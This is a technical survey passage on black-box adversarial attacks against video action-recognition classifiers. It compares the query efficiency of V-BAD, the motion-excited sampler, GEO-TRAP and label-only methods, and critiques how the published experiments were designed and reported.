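A tester comparing classifiers should also run an attack that uses no surrogate. On UCF-101, untargeted V-BAD needed 784 queries for CNN+LSTM and 3,642 for I3D, so CNN+LSTM looks far less robust. Pixel-wise NES, which uses no surrogate, needed 12,628 for CNN+LSTM and 11,571 for I3D, which makes CNN+LSTM look slightly more robust. V-BAD's image models resemble part of CNN+LSTM, so its query counts partly measure that resemblance.

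## Shaping the search noise with the video's own motion

A video's motion can serve as a prior without help from any other model, and a tester can measure it before sending the first query. Zhang and colleagues' motion-excited sampler uses this motion to draw the attack's search directions. Pixels with equal motion receive equal noise, so each direction consists of patches instead of fine-grained noise. The rest of the attack is the running gradient estimate from image attacks. In the original tests, the attack needed fewer queries than V-BAD, but it is much less clear that motion is the reason.

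### Motion maps

Compressed video files already contain a rough record of motion. *Compressed Video Action Recognition* (Wu, Zaheer and colleagues, 2017) describes how encoders store a few frames whole (I-frames) and most others as changes from an earlier frame (P-frames). For each block of pixels, a P-frame holds a motion vector that points to the block's source in the earlier frame, plus a correction for any remaining difference. *MM-ViT* (2021) gives the typical block size as 16 × 16 pixels and likens the vectors to coarse optical flow.

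Each vector covers only the motion since the previous frame, so the sampler adds vectors up over intervals of 12 frames. Suppose a pixel in column 40 of the third frame has a vector of 3 columns. Its content was in column 37 of the second frame. If the vector there is 2 columns, the content started in column 35 of the first frame, the I-frame, and the accumulated motion is 5 columns. Wu and colleagues found that accumulated vectors form clearer patterns than the original ones. A network given only accumulated vectors classified 63.9% of test videos correctly on one split of UCF-101, compared with 58.3% for the original vectors and 88.4% for I-frames alone.

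Each interval yields one map, taken from its last frame, with a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel. Zhang and colleagues also tried optical flow, which has a separate value for each pixel. The video file doesn't contain optical flow, so they had to compute it with the TV-L1 algorithm. Obtaining either kind of map takes no queries to the classifier.

### How the lookup fills in the noise

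The sampler draws one frame of random noise for the whole clip. To fill a pixel of the search direction, it reads that pixel's motion value and uses the value as a position in the noise frame:

$$r_s[x,y]=r[u,v],\qquad (u,v)=m[x,y]$$

Here $m$ is the motion map, $r$ the random noise and $r_s$ the resulting direction. A frame of 4 × 4 pixels is enough to show the effect. Rows and columns count from zero, and a motion of (1, 2) means one row down and two columns to the right:

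$$m=\begin{pmatrix}(0,0)&(0,0)&(1,2)&(1,2)\\(0,0)&(0,0)&(1,2)&(1,2)\\(0,0)&(0,0)&(0,0)&(0,0)\\(3,1)&(3,1)&(0,0)&(0,0)\end{pmatrix}$$

$$r=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&-1.1&0.8&0.5\\-0.6&1.4&-0.9&0.2\\1.0&-0.4&0.7&-1.3\\0.1&0.6&-0.2&1.2\end{pmatrix}\quad r_s=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.3&-0.9&-0.9\\0.3&0.3&-0.9&-0.9\\0.3&0.3&0.3&0.3\\0.6&0.6&0.3&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The sixteen pixels share three noise values. The four pixels that moved by (1, 2) all take the value in row 1, column 2, which is −0.9, and the ten static pixels all take the value in the top left corner.

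Zhang and colleagues call this warping the noise, but the noise does not travel with the object in the way the name suggests. For that, each pixel would need the noise value from the position its content came from. The content of the pixel in row 1, column 2 came from row 0, column 0, and that of its right-hand neighbour came from row 0, column 1. The two pixels would therefore receive 0.3 and −1.1, but the sampler gives both −0.9.

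The motion values therefore serve only to group pixels with equal motion. All entries of the noise frame are independent draws from the same distribution, so an object that moved twice as far, or in the opposite direction, would get its noise from a different entry with the same distribution. Reversing every movement in the video leaves the distribution of search directions unchanged, as long as different motions still point to different entries.

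This grouping greatly shrinks the search space. A 224 × 224 frame has 196 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, so with one vector per block it has at most 588 free noise values across the three colour channels, compared with 150,528 for ordinary noise. Accumulating vectors can raise this number by splitting a block, because its pixels may trace back to different blocks of an earlier frame. All static pixels in the clip share one value per channel, so if nothing moved, the attack could only add a uniform tint to the whole video.

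The maps also don't line up with the frames in time. The published algorithm draws maps from the whole video, assigns them to the frames of the clip, and redraws them every ten steps, so a frame's noise may follow the outline of something that moved several seconds earlier. A six-second video at 25 frames per second gives only 12 maps, so a clip of more than 12 frames has to reuse some, although the algorithm specifies drawing without replacement.

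### One step of the attack

Each step uses three queries. The first two correct the running gradient estimate, using the shaped noise as the search direction. The correction is simply added to the estimate, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used a multiplicative update under a pixel cap. The third query comes after the signed step and shows whether the label has changed. A budget of 60,000 queries therefore allows 20,000 steps.

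Checking for success only every tenth step would reduce the average from 3 queries per step to 2.1, but could delay detecting a success by a few steps.

The settings are coarse. Zhang and colleagues set both the noise weight and the probe distance to 0.1, so the noise changes a typical pixel value by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or about two and a half steps of an ordinary 8-bit video. Much of the probe could therefore survive being saved to a lightly compressed file, unlike V-BAD's probe. The signed step of 0.025 is nearly as large as the untargeted budget of 0.03. A pixel value can cross its whole allowed range in three steps, so the attack keeps most of its information from earlier steps in the running estimate rather than in the video.

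### Untargeted results

The main experiment used one correctly classified video per class, a perturbation budget of 0.03 and a limit of 60,000 queries. NES and Bandits, the running-estimate method of Ilyas and colleagues, are image attacks extended to video. Each cell gives the average number of queries (ANQ), counting a failed attack as 60,000, and the success rate.

| Target and dataset | NES | Bandits | V-BAD | Optical flow | Motion vectors |
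|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 23,531 (69.2%) | 10,590 (89.1%) | 8,819 (97.0%) | 6,101 (96.0%) | 4,748 (98.0%) |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 13,237 (84.3%) | 4,549 (99.8%) | 5,064 (100%) | 3,306 (100%) | 3,915 (100%) |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 11,423 (89.3%) | 3,697 (99.0%) | 4,047 (99.8%) | 3,415 (99.3%) | 2,717 (99.0%) |
| I3D, Something-Something V2 | 11,552 (87.0%) | 968 (100%) | 7,239 (97.7%) | 735 (98.9%) | 592 (100%) |
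| TSN2D, UCF-101 | 41,328 (34.7%) | 24,890 (66.3%) | 17,638 (91.1%) | 6,598 (97.0%) | 5,353 (99.0%) |
| TSN2D, HMDB-51 | 19,407 (76.5%) | 4,261 (100%) | 2,405 (100%) | 842 (100%) | 831 (100%) |
| TSN2D, Kinetics-400 | 20,698 (71.9%) | 6,149 (97.5%) | 2,623 (99.8%) | 2,631 (98.8%) | 1,715 (99.8%) |
| TSN2D, Something-Something V2 | 1,698 (99.4%) | 435 (99.4%) | 495 (100%) | 315 (100%) | 244 (100%) |

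(The 99.8% for Bandits on HMDB-51 can't come from one video in each of 51 classes, since a single failure would lower the rate to 98.0%.)

Motion vectors had the lowest ANQ in seven of the eight rows. Part of that lead comes from including failed attacks in the average. For I3D on UCF-101, the ANQ was 10,590 for Bandits and 4,748 for motion vectors, while successful attacks alone averaged about 4,550 and 3,630 queries. But averaging only over successes favors Bandits, because it leaves out the videos Bandits failed on, which were probably the hard ones.

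The motion prior may not be why the attack needed only a few hundred queries on Something-Something V2, where recognition depends most on motion. Bandits, which uses no motion, needed only 968 queries against I3D on the same dataset. TSN2D classifies just 35.1% of the dataset correctly, and many of those classifications are probably correct by so small a margin that any attack can change them with few queries.

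Relative to Bandits, motion vectors saved a larger share of queries against TSN2D (44% to 80%) than against I3D (14% to 55%) on every dataset. TSN2D ignores frame order, so if the sampler worked by disrupting a network's use of motion, it should have helped more against I3D. Smoother noise within each frame would explain the result better.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a classifier with higher accuracy on clean videos is likely to be more robust. Most of their evidence comes from comparisons across datasets, which differ in far more than the classifier's accuracy. On UCF-101, however, the more accurate classifier, I3D, took slightly fewer queries to attack than TSN2D.

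### Targeted attacks and later reruns

For targeted attacks, the budget rose to 0.05 and the limit to 200,000 queries. On Something-Something V2, the sampler averaged fewer than 25,000 queries with either kind of motion map, while V-BAD averaged 71,791 against I3D and 52,182 against TSN2D. On HMDB-51, the sampler used over 10,000 fewer queries than V-BAD against I3D, at a similar success rate. Against TSN2D, it used about half as many queries as V-BAD and succeeded on 92.2% of videos, compared with 64.9% for V-BAD. The paper defines only the untargeted loss, so it is unclear whether the sampler used more of the classifier's scores than V-BAD, which needs only the top one.

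A later comparison reversed the untargeted ranking. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) reports results for both attacks on 100 UCF-101 videos. In untargeted attacks with a limit of 15,000 queries, V-BAD averaged 2,450 to 4,890 queries across four classifiers, and the motion sampler averaged 4,744 to 8,132. V-BAD's success rate was equal or higher on every classifier. In targeted attacks with a limit of 30,000 queries, the two attacks' query counts were within about 12% of each other, and the motion sampler succeeded more often on three of the four classifiers.

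The lower limit can't explain all of this. If each failure counts as 15,000 queries, V-BAD's successes against that study's TSN took only about 60 queries each, or one or two steps. In the original tests, V-BAD's successes against TSN2D on the same dataset took about 13,500. The difference could come from a TSN whose gradients happened to resemble those of V-BAD's image models, or from how the two groups ran V-BAD. Neither paper's ranking should be treated as general.

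Li and colleagues also reran the sampler. Against their I3D on UCF-101, it averaged 7,400 queries and succeeded 94.4% of the time, worse than the original result despite a larger perturbation budget of 10/255 (about 0.039). Their I3D was also much less accurate, at 71.7% compared with 93.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more accurate classifiers resist the attack better.

### Logits, probabilities or cross-entropy

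The attack normally minimises the gap between the two highest logits:

$$L=\max\big(l_y-\max_{k\neq y}l_k,\,0\big)$$

The gap reaches zero when the runner-up class catches up with the true class $y$. Zhang and colleagues compared this loss with the same gap in probabilities and with cross-entropy, which depends on the logarithm of the true class's probability:

| Target and dataset | Cross-entropy | Probabilities | Logits |
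|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 3,452 (98.8%) | 3,089 (100%) | 2,423 (100%) |
| TSN2D, Kinetics-400 | 2,248 (100%) | 2,494 (100%) | 1,780 (100%) |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 17,362 (80.0%) | 13,217 (90.0%) | 6,876 (100%) |
| TSN2D, UCF-101 | 17,992 (73.3%) | 14,842 (81.2%) | 6,182 (100%) |

Logits did best throughout, and by a much wider margin on UCF-101, probably because classifiers are more confident there. With two classes and a true-class probability of 0.9999, the logits differ by 9.21. A probe that narrows this difference by 0.01 lowers the logit loss by 0.01 but the probability gap by only 0.000002. If the loss is the probability gap, early measurements therefore add almost nothing to the running estimate compared with later ones.

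A tester who receives probabilities can avoid this penalty. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the tester can compute the better loss from the two highest probabilities if the classifier returns them with enough digits.

### What the ablations rule out

Zhang and colleagues tested whether real motion matters by replacing the moving pixels' values in the motion maps with either random values between −50 and 50 or values that increase in sequence from left to right and top to bottom. Static pixels kept their value of zero. The tests used the same small sets of videos as the comparison of one-noise and multi-noise.

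| Target and dataset | Random values | Ordered values | Real motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 10,250 (96.3%) | 8,610 (98.8%) | 3,089 (100%) |
| TSN2D, Kinetics-400 | 9,166 (96.2%) | 8,429 (96.2%) | 2,494 (100%) |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 13,773 (93.3%) | 11,471 (96.7%) | 6,876 (100%) |
| TSN2D, UCF-101 | 17,718 (83.3%) | 17,116 (86.7%) | 8,399 (100%) |

Both replacements keep the outline of the moving region and the uniform noise outside it. The ordered version halved the queries for I3D on UCF-101 but came within 5% of plain one-noise in the other three rows, so knowing where the movement is contributes little by itself. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the attack gains by separating moving parts from the background.

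Zhang and colleagues conclude that the movement pattern is the key factor, but their experiment removes smoothness along with motion, and either loss could have caused the extra queries. The replacements break up the patches because neighbouring pixels with different values take their noise from different entries of the noise frame, which fills the moving region with fine-grained noise. This happens even when the values are ordered, because adjacent entries of the noise frame are independent.

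The loss function may also have changed between the columns. The real-motion results on Kinetics-400 match the probability results in the comparison of losses, while the result for I3D on UCF-101 matches the logit result. The paper does not say which loss the replaced maps used. If they used probabilities on UCF-101, the comparable real-motion result would be 13,217 queries at 90.0%, which is no better than either replacement. The Kinetics-400 results are more reliable, since real motion outperforms both replacements there by a wide margin with any of the three losses.

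### Block size and smoothness

Smooth noise saves queries even on images, where nothing moves. The tiles of Ilyas and colleagues cut average queries by a factor of 1.8 when failed attacks are counted at the query limit. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) recommends drawing noise only from the low frequencies of an image, where adversarial directions are denser. Using real motion instead of the ordered values cut queries by factors of 1.7 to 3.4. Plain blocks could account for much of that saving, and blocks larger than the 6 × 6 tiles might account for all of it.

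Motion vectors usually beat optical flow, which fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a 16 × 16 block captures the overall movement more reliably than a single pixel. The lookup may also contribute, because flow varies slightly from pixel to pixel. Two neighbours on the same object may therefore get their noise from different entries, which breaks up patches that motion vectors would keep whole.

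In *Supplementary Material of Motion-Excited Sampler*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues adjusted the start and length of the intervals by hand to get clearer maps for two Kinetics-400 videos, and saved more than 10,000 queries on one and 30,000 on the other. Two chosen videos are weak evidence because the search is random. When Li and colleagues repeated one targeted experiment with the sampler five times, even the average query count over all videos ranged from 20,290 to 25,312. A clearer map would also have larger and more coherent patches.

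Zhang and colleagues report that the videos on which the attack failed tended to have faint, unrecognisable motion maps. Such failures are expected from the lookup, because it gives most of the frame the same noise value when there is little motion. One of these videos, of someone driving a golf ball, had a true-class probability of 0.9999, so the classifier's confidence may have contributed to the failure as much as the map did. A tester can check the maps beforehand and use ordinary or tiled noise for nearly static videos, where a failure of the motion sampler is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

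The supplement also tests whether the perturbations disturb motion. A network trained on optical flow from Something-Something V2 reached 40.6% accuracy on flow from the original videos and 12.4% on flow from the adversarial ones, although the attack had targeted a network that takes colour frames as input. The perturbations clearly degrade the flow estimates, but the test doesn't include a comparison with patchy noise of the same strength, so it can't establish that the motion prior is responsible.

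An easy control, still missing, would be to give each frame the motion map of an unrelated video. The patches would keep their typical sizes and shapes but no longer match anything in the scene. If the query count stayed the same, smoothness alone would explain the benefit. If it rose, the outlines of moving objects would matter, perhaps because the gradient tends to keep its sign within an object. A second control with random vectors on a plain 16 × 16 grid would show whether irregular patches are any better than squares. Li and colleagues raise a separate doubt, that the clean video's motion need not match how an effective perturbation changes over time.

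## Warping one noise frame across time

In 2021, Li and colleagues proposed GEO-TRAP (geometrically transformed perturbations), which draws one frame of random noise, then moves and resizes it at random to fill each frame of the clip. It does not use the clean video's motion, but it needed fewer queries than the motion sampler in most published tests. They attribute this to the structure that the warping creates over time. But the warping also makes the noise coarser within many frames, and coarser noise reduces the number of queries needed even on still images.

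### From one noise frame to sixteen

Each step starts with a noise frame of the video's height, width and colour channels, with every entry taken from a standard normal distribution. For each video frame, the tester then draws a few transformation parameters from the same distribution. These fill a matrix $M$ that sends position $(u,v)$ in the noise frame to position $(p,q)$ in the video frame:

$$\begin{pmatrix}p\\q\\1\end{pmatrix}=M\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

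Each pixel of the search direction takes the noise value that lands on it. Li and colleagues define three kinds of matrix, called translation-dilation, similarity and affine:

$$M_{\text{TD}}=\begin{pmatrix}a&0&c\\0&a&d\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad M_{\text{S}}=\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c\\-b&a&d\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad M_{\text{A}}=\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c\\e&f&d\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Translation-dilation has three parameters, $a$ to resize the noise and $c$ and $d$ to shift it. Similarity has a fourth, which allows rotation. Affine has six and can also stretch and skew the noise. The main experiments use translation-dilation.

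A row of six noise values, (0.3, −1.1, 0.8, 0.5, −0.6, 1.4), shows the effect of scaling when positions are measured from the row's centre and each pixel copies the nearest value. A scale of 2 gives (−1.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, −0.6), so the two middle values cover two pixels each and the outermost two leave the frame. A scale of 1/3 gives (0, 0, −1.1, −0.6, 0, 0), because the shrunken noise doesn't reach the two pixels at each end. A negative scale, which occurs half the time, also turns the frame upside down.

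For 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels, GEO-TRAP replaces 602,112 independent noise values with 37,632 and adds 48 transformation parameters, for a total of 37,680. The total is 37,696 for similarity transformations and 37,728 for affine ones. This makes the search space about a sixteenth of its original size, but the reduction can't explain GEO-TRAP's advantage, because one-noise uses the same 37,632 noise values without the transformation parameters and its cosines were no better than chance. Unlike one-noise, GEO-TRAP draws new transformations at every step, so its running gradient estimate isn't limited to patterns that are the same in every frame.

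The warped noise $u$ then enters the two-query update of the running estimate $v$. In the notation used earlier, the paper's equation for the correction is

$$\Delta=\frac{L\big(x+\tau(v-\delta u)\big)-L\big(x+\tau(v+\delta u)\big)}{\tau\delta}\,u,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\eta\Delta$$

If the loss is higher at $v+\delta u$, $\Delta$ points opposite to $u$, so subtracting it moves $v$ towards $u$. The signed step against $v$ then lowers the loss, as intended. The printed algorithm seems to swap the two losses, which would make the classifier more confident in the true class. Anyone reimplementing the attack should therefore use the equation.

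GEO-TRAP also needs access to more than the top class's score. Its untargeted loss compares the two highest probabilities. Its targeted loss is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability, and the attack starts from the original video, where that class may rank far down the list. V-BAD's targeted attack uses only the top class's score, so its query counts come from a harder setting.

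### Query counts and how far to trust them

Li and colleagues attacked one correctly classified video from each of the 101 UCF-101 classes and four from each of the 27 Jester classes. They capped the perturbation at 10/255 and the queries at 60,000 per untargeted attack and 200,000 per targeted one. Each cell gives the average number of queries (ANQ) and the success rate.

| Dataset and goal | Attack | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
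|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester, untargeted | Motion sampler | 4,549 (99.0%) | 1,906 (100%) | 6,269 (91.3%) | 3,029 (99.4%) |
| | GEO-TRAP | 1,602 (100%) | 521 (100%) | 3,315 (92.4%) | 1,599 (100%) |
| Jester, targeted | Motion sampler | 26,704 (98.2%) | 33,087 (100%) | 63,721 (80.9%) | 39,037 (90.7%) |
| | GEO-TRAP | 6,198 (100%) | 7,788 (100%) | 41,294 (92.6%) | 19,542 (98.2%) |
| UCF-101, untargeted | Motion sampler | 14,336 (81.6%) | 4,673 (97.2%) | 20,369 (75.8%) | 7,400 (94.4%) |
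| | GEO-TRAP | 11,490 (86.2%) | 1,547 (98.8%) | 17,716 (76.1%) | 4,887 (97.4%) |
| UCF-101, targeted | Motion sampler | 100,467 (71.1%) | 57,126 (86.0%) | 151,409 (31.6%) | 96,498 (59.6%) |
| | GEO-TRAP | 71,820 (85.8%) | 21,878 (95.0%) | 141,629 (40.0%) | 76,708 (74.6%) |

GEO-TRAP had the lower ANQ in every comparison, by 6% to 77%. The reduction was largest for targeted attacks on C3D and SlowFast with Jester, and smallest for targeted attacks on TPN with UCF-101. There, failed attacks account for about 120,000 of GEO-TRAP's ANQ of 141,629. Its successful attacks averaged roughly 54,000 queries, compared with 46,000 for the motion sampler, so GEO-TRAP's ANQ was lower only because it succeeded on more videos.

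Some of the reported numbers don't fit the description of the experiment. The ANQ is supposed to include failed attacks, but with a limit of 60,000 queries, a 7.6% failure rate alone would add 4,560 queries to the average, more than the 3,315 reported for TPN on Jester. A success rate of 99.4% is also impossible in a single run on 108 videos. Perhaps some table entries average several runs or count some failures differently.

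Li and colleagues ran the targeted attack on I3D with Jester five times, with new random noise and target classes each time, which gives stronger evidence than a single run. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, GEO-TRAP averaged 8,912 queries and always succeeded, while the motion sampler averaged 23,746 and succeeded 95.2% of the time. GEO-TRAP's worst run took 11,782 queries, well below the motion sampler's best of 20,290. But GEO-TRAP's best run took 5,758, about half as many as its worst, so a difference of 10% or 20% between single runs is weak evidence that one attack is better.

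The supplement's results can also be used to check the first-order estimate for pixel-capped attacks, under which doubling the budget should cut the number of queries to a quarter. In untargeted attacks on Jester, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cut GEO-TRAP's ANQ about fourfold on SlowFast (from 553 to 137) and I3D (from 2,312 to 551). It cut ANQ more than eightfold on C3D (from 2,614 to 311), but only from 4,518 to 3,147 on TPN, where some attacks failed at both budgets.

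The rerun in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, which also covered 50 HMDB-51 and 400 Kinetics-400 videos, found smaller gains under its lower query limits. GEO-TRAP used 5% to 53% fewer queries than the motion sampler in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the untargeted attack on C3D with Kinetics-400, where GEO-TRAP needed 3,436 queries and the motion sampler needed 2,485. The low limits reduce these differences because every failure counts as the same number of queries for both attacks.

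The rerun also includes V-BAD, which Li and colleagues left out because the motion sampler had beaten it in an earlier study. V-BAD needed fewer queries than GEO-TRAP in 10 of the 12 untargeted comparisons, while GEO-TRAP needed fewer in all 12 targeted ones. (One entry looks like a copying error. GEO-TRAP has the same average, 3,782, for two classifiers on UCF-101, and for one of them this would leave only about 43 queries per success.)

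### From cosines to queries

In the first-step comparison by Li and colleagues, GEO-TRAP had the highest average cosine for every loss on both datasets. The cosines below are in thousandths. The calculated columns show the squared ratio of the two attacks' cosines, which predicts how many times more queries the motion sampler should need.

| Loss | Jester, GEO-TRAP | Jester, motion sampler | Predicted query ratio | UCF-101, GEO-TRAP | UCF-101, motion sampler | Predicted query ratio |
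|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 2.00 | 1.42 | 2.0 | 2.57 | 1.46 | 3.1 |
| Untargeted, score gap plus a margin | 1.49 | 1.19 | 1.6 | 2.36 | 1.80 | 1.7 |
| Untargeted, score gap | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.8 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 2.4 |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2.49 | 1.66 | 2.3 |

For targeted attacks on Jester, the predicted ratio was 2.0, and the measured ratio was 2.0 on I3D, 4.3 on C3D, 4.2 on SlowFast and 1.5 on TPN. On UCF-101, the predicted ratio was 3.1, and the measured ratios ranged from 1.1 on TPN to 2.6 on SlowFast. Failed attacks lower the measured ratios because both methods use the full 200,000 queries on them. The cosines also describe only the clean video, while a targeted attack uses most of its queries on videos it has already altered. They predict which attack needs fewer queries but are a poor guide to the size of the difference.

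### Does the gain come from time?

Li and colleagues suggest that noise with structure over time is more likely to disrupt a video's motion. The attack draws each frame's parameters independently, so the noise doesn't gradually move or grow, even though they describe the warped frames as a geometric progression. One frame may enlarge the noise by a factor of 1.8, the next may shrink it to a third and turn it over, and the one after that may move most of it out of view. Shuffling the frames of a search direction would leave its distribution unchanged, so the noise contains no information about which frame comes first.

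The shared noise frame links the video frames only weakly. Each frame has its own scale and shift, so a given pixel rarely gets the same noise value in two frames. Averaged over many draws, the frames share mostly coarse patterns, such as a tendency to brighten or darken together. Fresh noise in every frame, resized the same way, might therefore work nearly as well.

The difference between the datasets doesn't support the motion explanation either. GEO-TRAP's squared cosine was 2.2 to 4.2 times that of multi-noise on Jester and 5.0 to 7.3 times on UCF-101. If the warping worked by disrupting motion, the gain should have been larger on Jester.

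Tests of the separate transformations suggest that resizing matters most. These are the ANQs for untargeted attacks on Jester:

| Transformation | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 3,340 | 1,316 | 5,305 | 3,943 |
| Dilation only | 1,407 | 325 | 3,574 | 1,239 |
| Translation-dilation | 1,602 | 521 | 3,315 | 1,599 |
| Similarity | 1,621 | 532 | 3,746 | 1,629 |
| Affine | 2,716 | 1,057 | 4,579 | 2,679 |

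The supplement adds targeted attacks on Jester and untargeted ones on UCF-101, bringing the total to 12 comparisons. Dilation alone used fewer queries than translation-dilation in nine of them, and translation alone used more in all 12. Many of the differences between dilation and translation-dilation are small enough to be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that shifting the noise helps when the attack already resizes it.

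Resizing the noise can help for a reason unrelated to time. Enlarging it spreads each value over a patch of pixels, like the tiles in image attacks. This smoother noise could explain part of GEO-TRAP's gain, and part of the motion sampler's.

It also better explains why affine warping needed up to twice as many queries. An affine matrix can stretch the noise along one axis while squeezing it along the other, which makes smooth patches rarer. Li and colleagues attribute the extra queries to a larger search space, but affine warping adds only 48 numbers to 37,680.

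How often the noise grows depends on how the code applies the matrix. As printed, the matrix maps the noise frame to the video frame, so a scale with an absolute value above 1 enlarges the noise, which happens in 32% of frames. Common image-warping routines map the video frame back to the noise frame, so an absolute value below 1 enlarges the noise. This happens in 68% of frames, and in about one frame in ten the noise grows more than eightfold.

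Under the printed convention, the smoothness added by enlargement could raise the squared cosine to little more than twice that of independent noise, even if the gradient were constant across each frame. This estimate assumes that each pixel copies the nearest noise value. Blending neighbouring values would smooth the noise further. The measured factor of up to 7.3 is well above this estimate, but smoothness could account for all of it under the reverse convention.

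Two results suggest that smoothness isn't the whole explanation. First, adding rotation changes the share of frames in which the noise is enlarged from 32% to 61% under the printed convention, or from 68% to 39% under the reverse one. Yet the similarity transform's query count stayed within 17% of translation-dilation's in all 12 comparisons. Second, translation alone never enlarges the noise, but it still needed fewer queries than the motion sampler on C3D, SlowFast and TPN in all three settings. It needed more on I3D. Blending might explain the translation result, since a shift by a fraction of a pixel averages neighbouring noise values, but the shared noise frame may also contribute.

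### An experiment to separate the two causes

GEO-TRAP changes two things at once compared with multi-noise: the noise is coarser within frames, and all frames take it from one source. Four kinds of search noise would separate these effects:

| Search noise | Coarse within frames | Shared between frames |
|---|---|---|
| GEO-TRAP with dilation only | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh noise for every frame, resized by the same random scales | Yes | No |
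| One noise frame, shifted by whole pixels and wrapped at the edges | No | Yes |
| Multi-noise | No | No |

If resized noise drawn separately for each frame needed as few queries as GEO-TRAP, sharing the noise frame would be unnecessary and spatial smoothness would explain the gain. If it did no better than multi-noise, sharing would be essential. The whole-pixel shifts test sharing without enlargement or blending. A further variant could change the scale gradually from the first frame to the last, giving the noise the smooth progression that GEO-TRAP lacks.

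The comparison needs several runs. In the five-run experiment, GEO-TRAP's mean had a standard error of 11%, so the difference between two such means would have a standard error of about 16%. Five runs could detect a difference of a third or more. Using the same videos and target classes for every kind of noise would make the comparison more precise.

Someone with the classifier's weights can start without queries by generating thousands of patterns of each kind and averaging their squared cosines with the true gradient. This would test only the first step but would show fairly quickly whether the shared noise frame matters.

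### Search directions with far fewer numbers

GEO-TRAP still draws tens of thousands of noise values at each step. Procedural noise, a family of texture formulas from computer graphics, needs only a few parameters. For video, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, build one kind of perturbation by adding up copies of a smooth noise function $p$ at finer and finer scales:

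$$N(x,y,t)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{\Lambda}p\!\left(\frac{2^\ell x}{\lambda_x},\frac{2^\ell y}{\lambda_y},\frac{2^\ell t}{\lambda_t}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ set the size of the pattern within a frame, and $\lambda_t$ sets how slowly it changes over time. Unlike GEO-TRAP's noise, this pattern changes smoothly from frame to frame. The attack tunes the parameters on a surrogate model to find one perturbation that works on many videos. Xie and colleagues found that adding queries to the target improved the success rate only slightly. Their formula would also suit the experiment above, because a tester could use it to generate search directions and vary their smoothness in space and time separately.

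Smooth patterns of this kind already work on still images, where motion plays no part. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes patterns with only four parameters that fooled several image classifiers across many inputs. Low-frequency patterns also worked better than higher-frequency ones against an adversarially trained model.

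The colour-flicker attack in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* uses only 270 numbers for I3D, one for each colour channel of each frame. A single universal perturbation, trained on 20,000 Kinetics-400 videos, fooled the network on 93% of 5,000 others. The training used full access to the model, so the result doesn't indicate how many queries a black-box attack would need, but it shows that a useful perturbation can have very few parameters.

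Other attacks search a reduced space by querying the target. *Cube-Evo* (Zhan, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides the video into cube-shaped tiles. According to *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, it searches over these tiles with a random evolutionary algorithm. It doesn't estimate a gradient, so its benefit from having fewer numbers to search doesn't come from a better cosine between the estimated and true gradients.

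*TenAd* reports by far the lowest query counts. Its low-rank perturbation repeats one image in every frame, multiplied by a number that can strengthen, weaken or reverse it in that frame. Against C3D, with access only to the predicted label, the attack averaged 22.47 queries on UCF-101 with a success rate of 98.1%, and 22.36 queries on HMDB-51 with 99.2%. V-BAD averaged 71,481 and 68,584 queries in the same tests. The paper doesn't test GEO-TRAP.

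These counts aren't comparable with the others in this literature. TenAd tries to keep the overall length of the perturbation small but doesn't cap individual pixel values. In one demonstration, TenAd reports that adding 256 to every pixel value makes the classifier err, although the frames look almost the same. An ordinary 8-bit video can't store such values, and if they wrapped around, the video would be unchanged, so the classifier probably received numbers outside the valid range.

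The query count is also hard to reconcile with the method. Each update needs five measurements of how far the video can move in some direction before the label changes, and each measurement is a search that takes several queries. An average of 22 queries would cover about one update. Unless the paper counts queries differently, most successes must come from the starting pattern, which the attack can take from the smoothest components of the video itself. A rerun with valid pixel values and a fixed query budget would show how much of the reduction in queries comes from the low-rank form.

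## Attacking when only the predicted label is returned

NES, the motion sampler and GEO-TRAP all rely on small score differences between similar videos. With label-only access, most small changes to a video leave the label unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) points out that the loss becomes a step function, flat except at the decision boundary. Its method, Opt-attack, instead optimises how far a video must be perturbed in a given direction before its label changes, a distance that can be measured from labels alone.

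### The distance to the boundary

Let $f$ be the classifier's label, $y$ the true class and $\theta$ a direction, with one number for every pixel value in the clip. The distance to the boundary along $\theta$ is

$$g(\theta)=\min\left\{\lambda>0:\ f\!\left(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right)\neq y\right\}$$

In a targeted attack, the label must equal the target class instead. The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but the distance $g(\theta)$ usually changes gradually with the direction $\theta$, so the tester can estimate the gradient of $g$ from random changes to $\theta$, much as NES does for a loss, and turn towards a shorter distance. The attack starts from a video that the classifier already mislabels and keeps it mislabelled throughout, so the success rate is always 100%. The useful measure is the size of the perturbation after a given number of queries.

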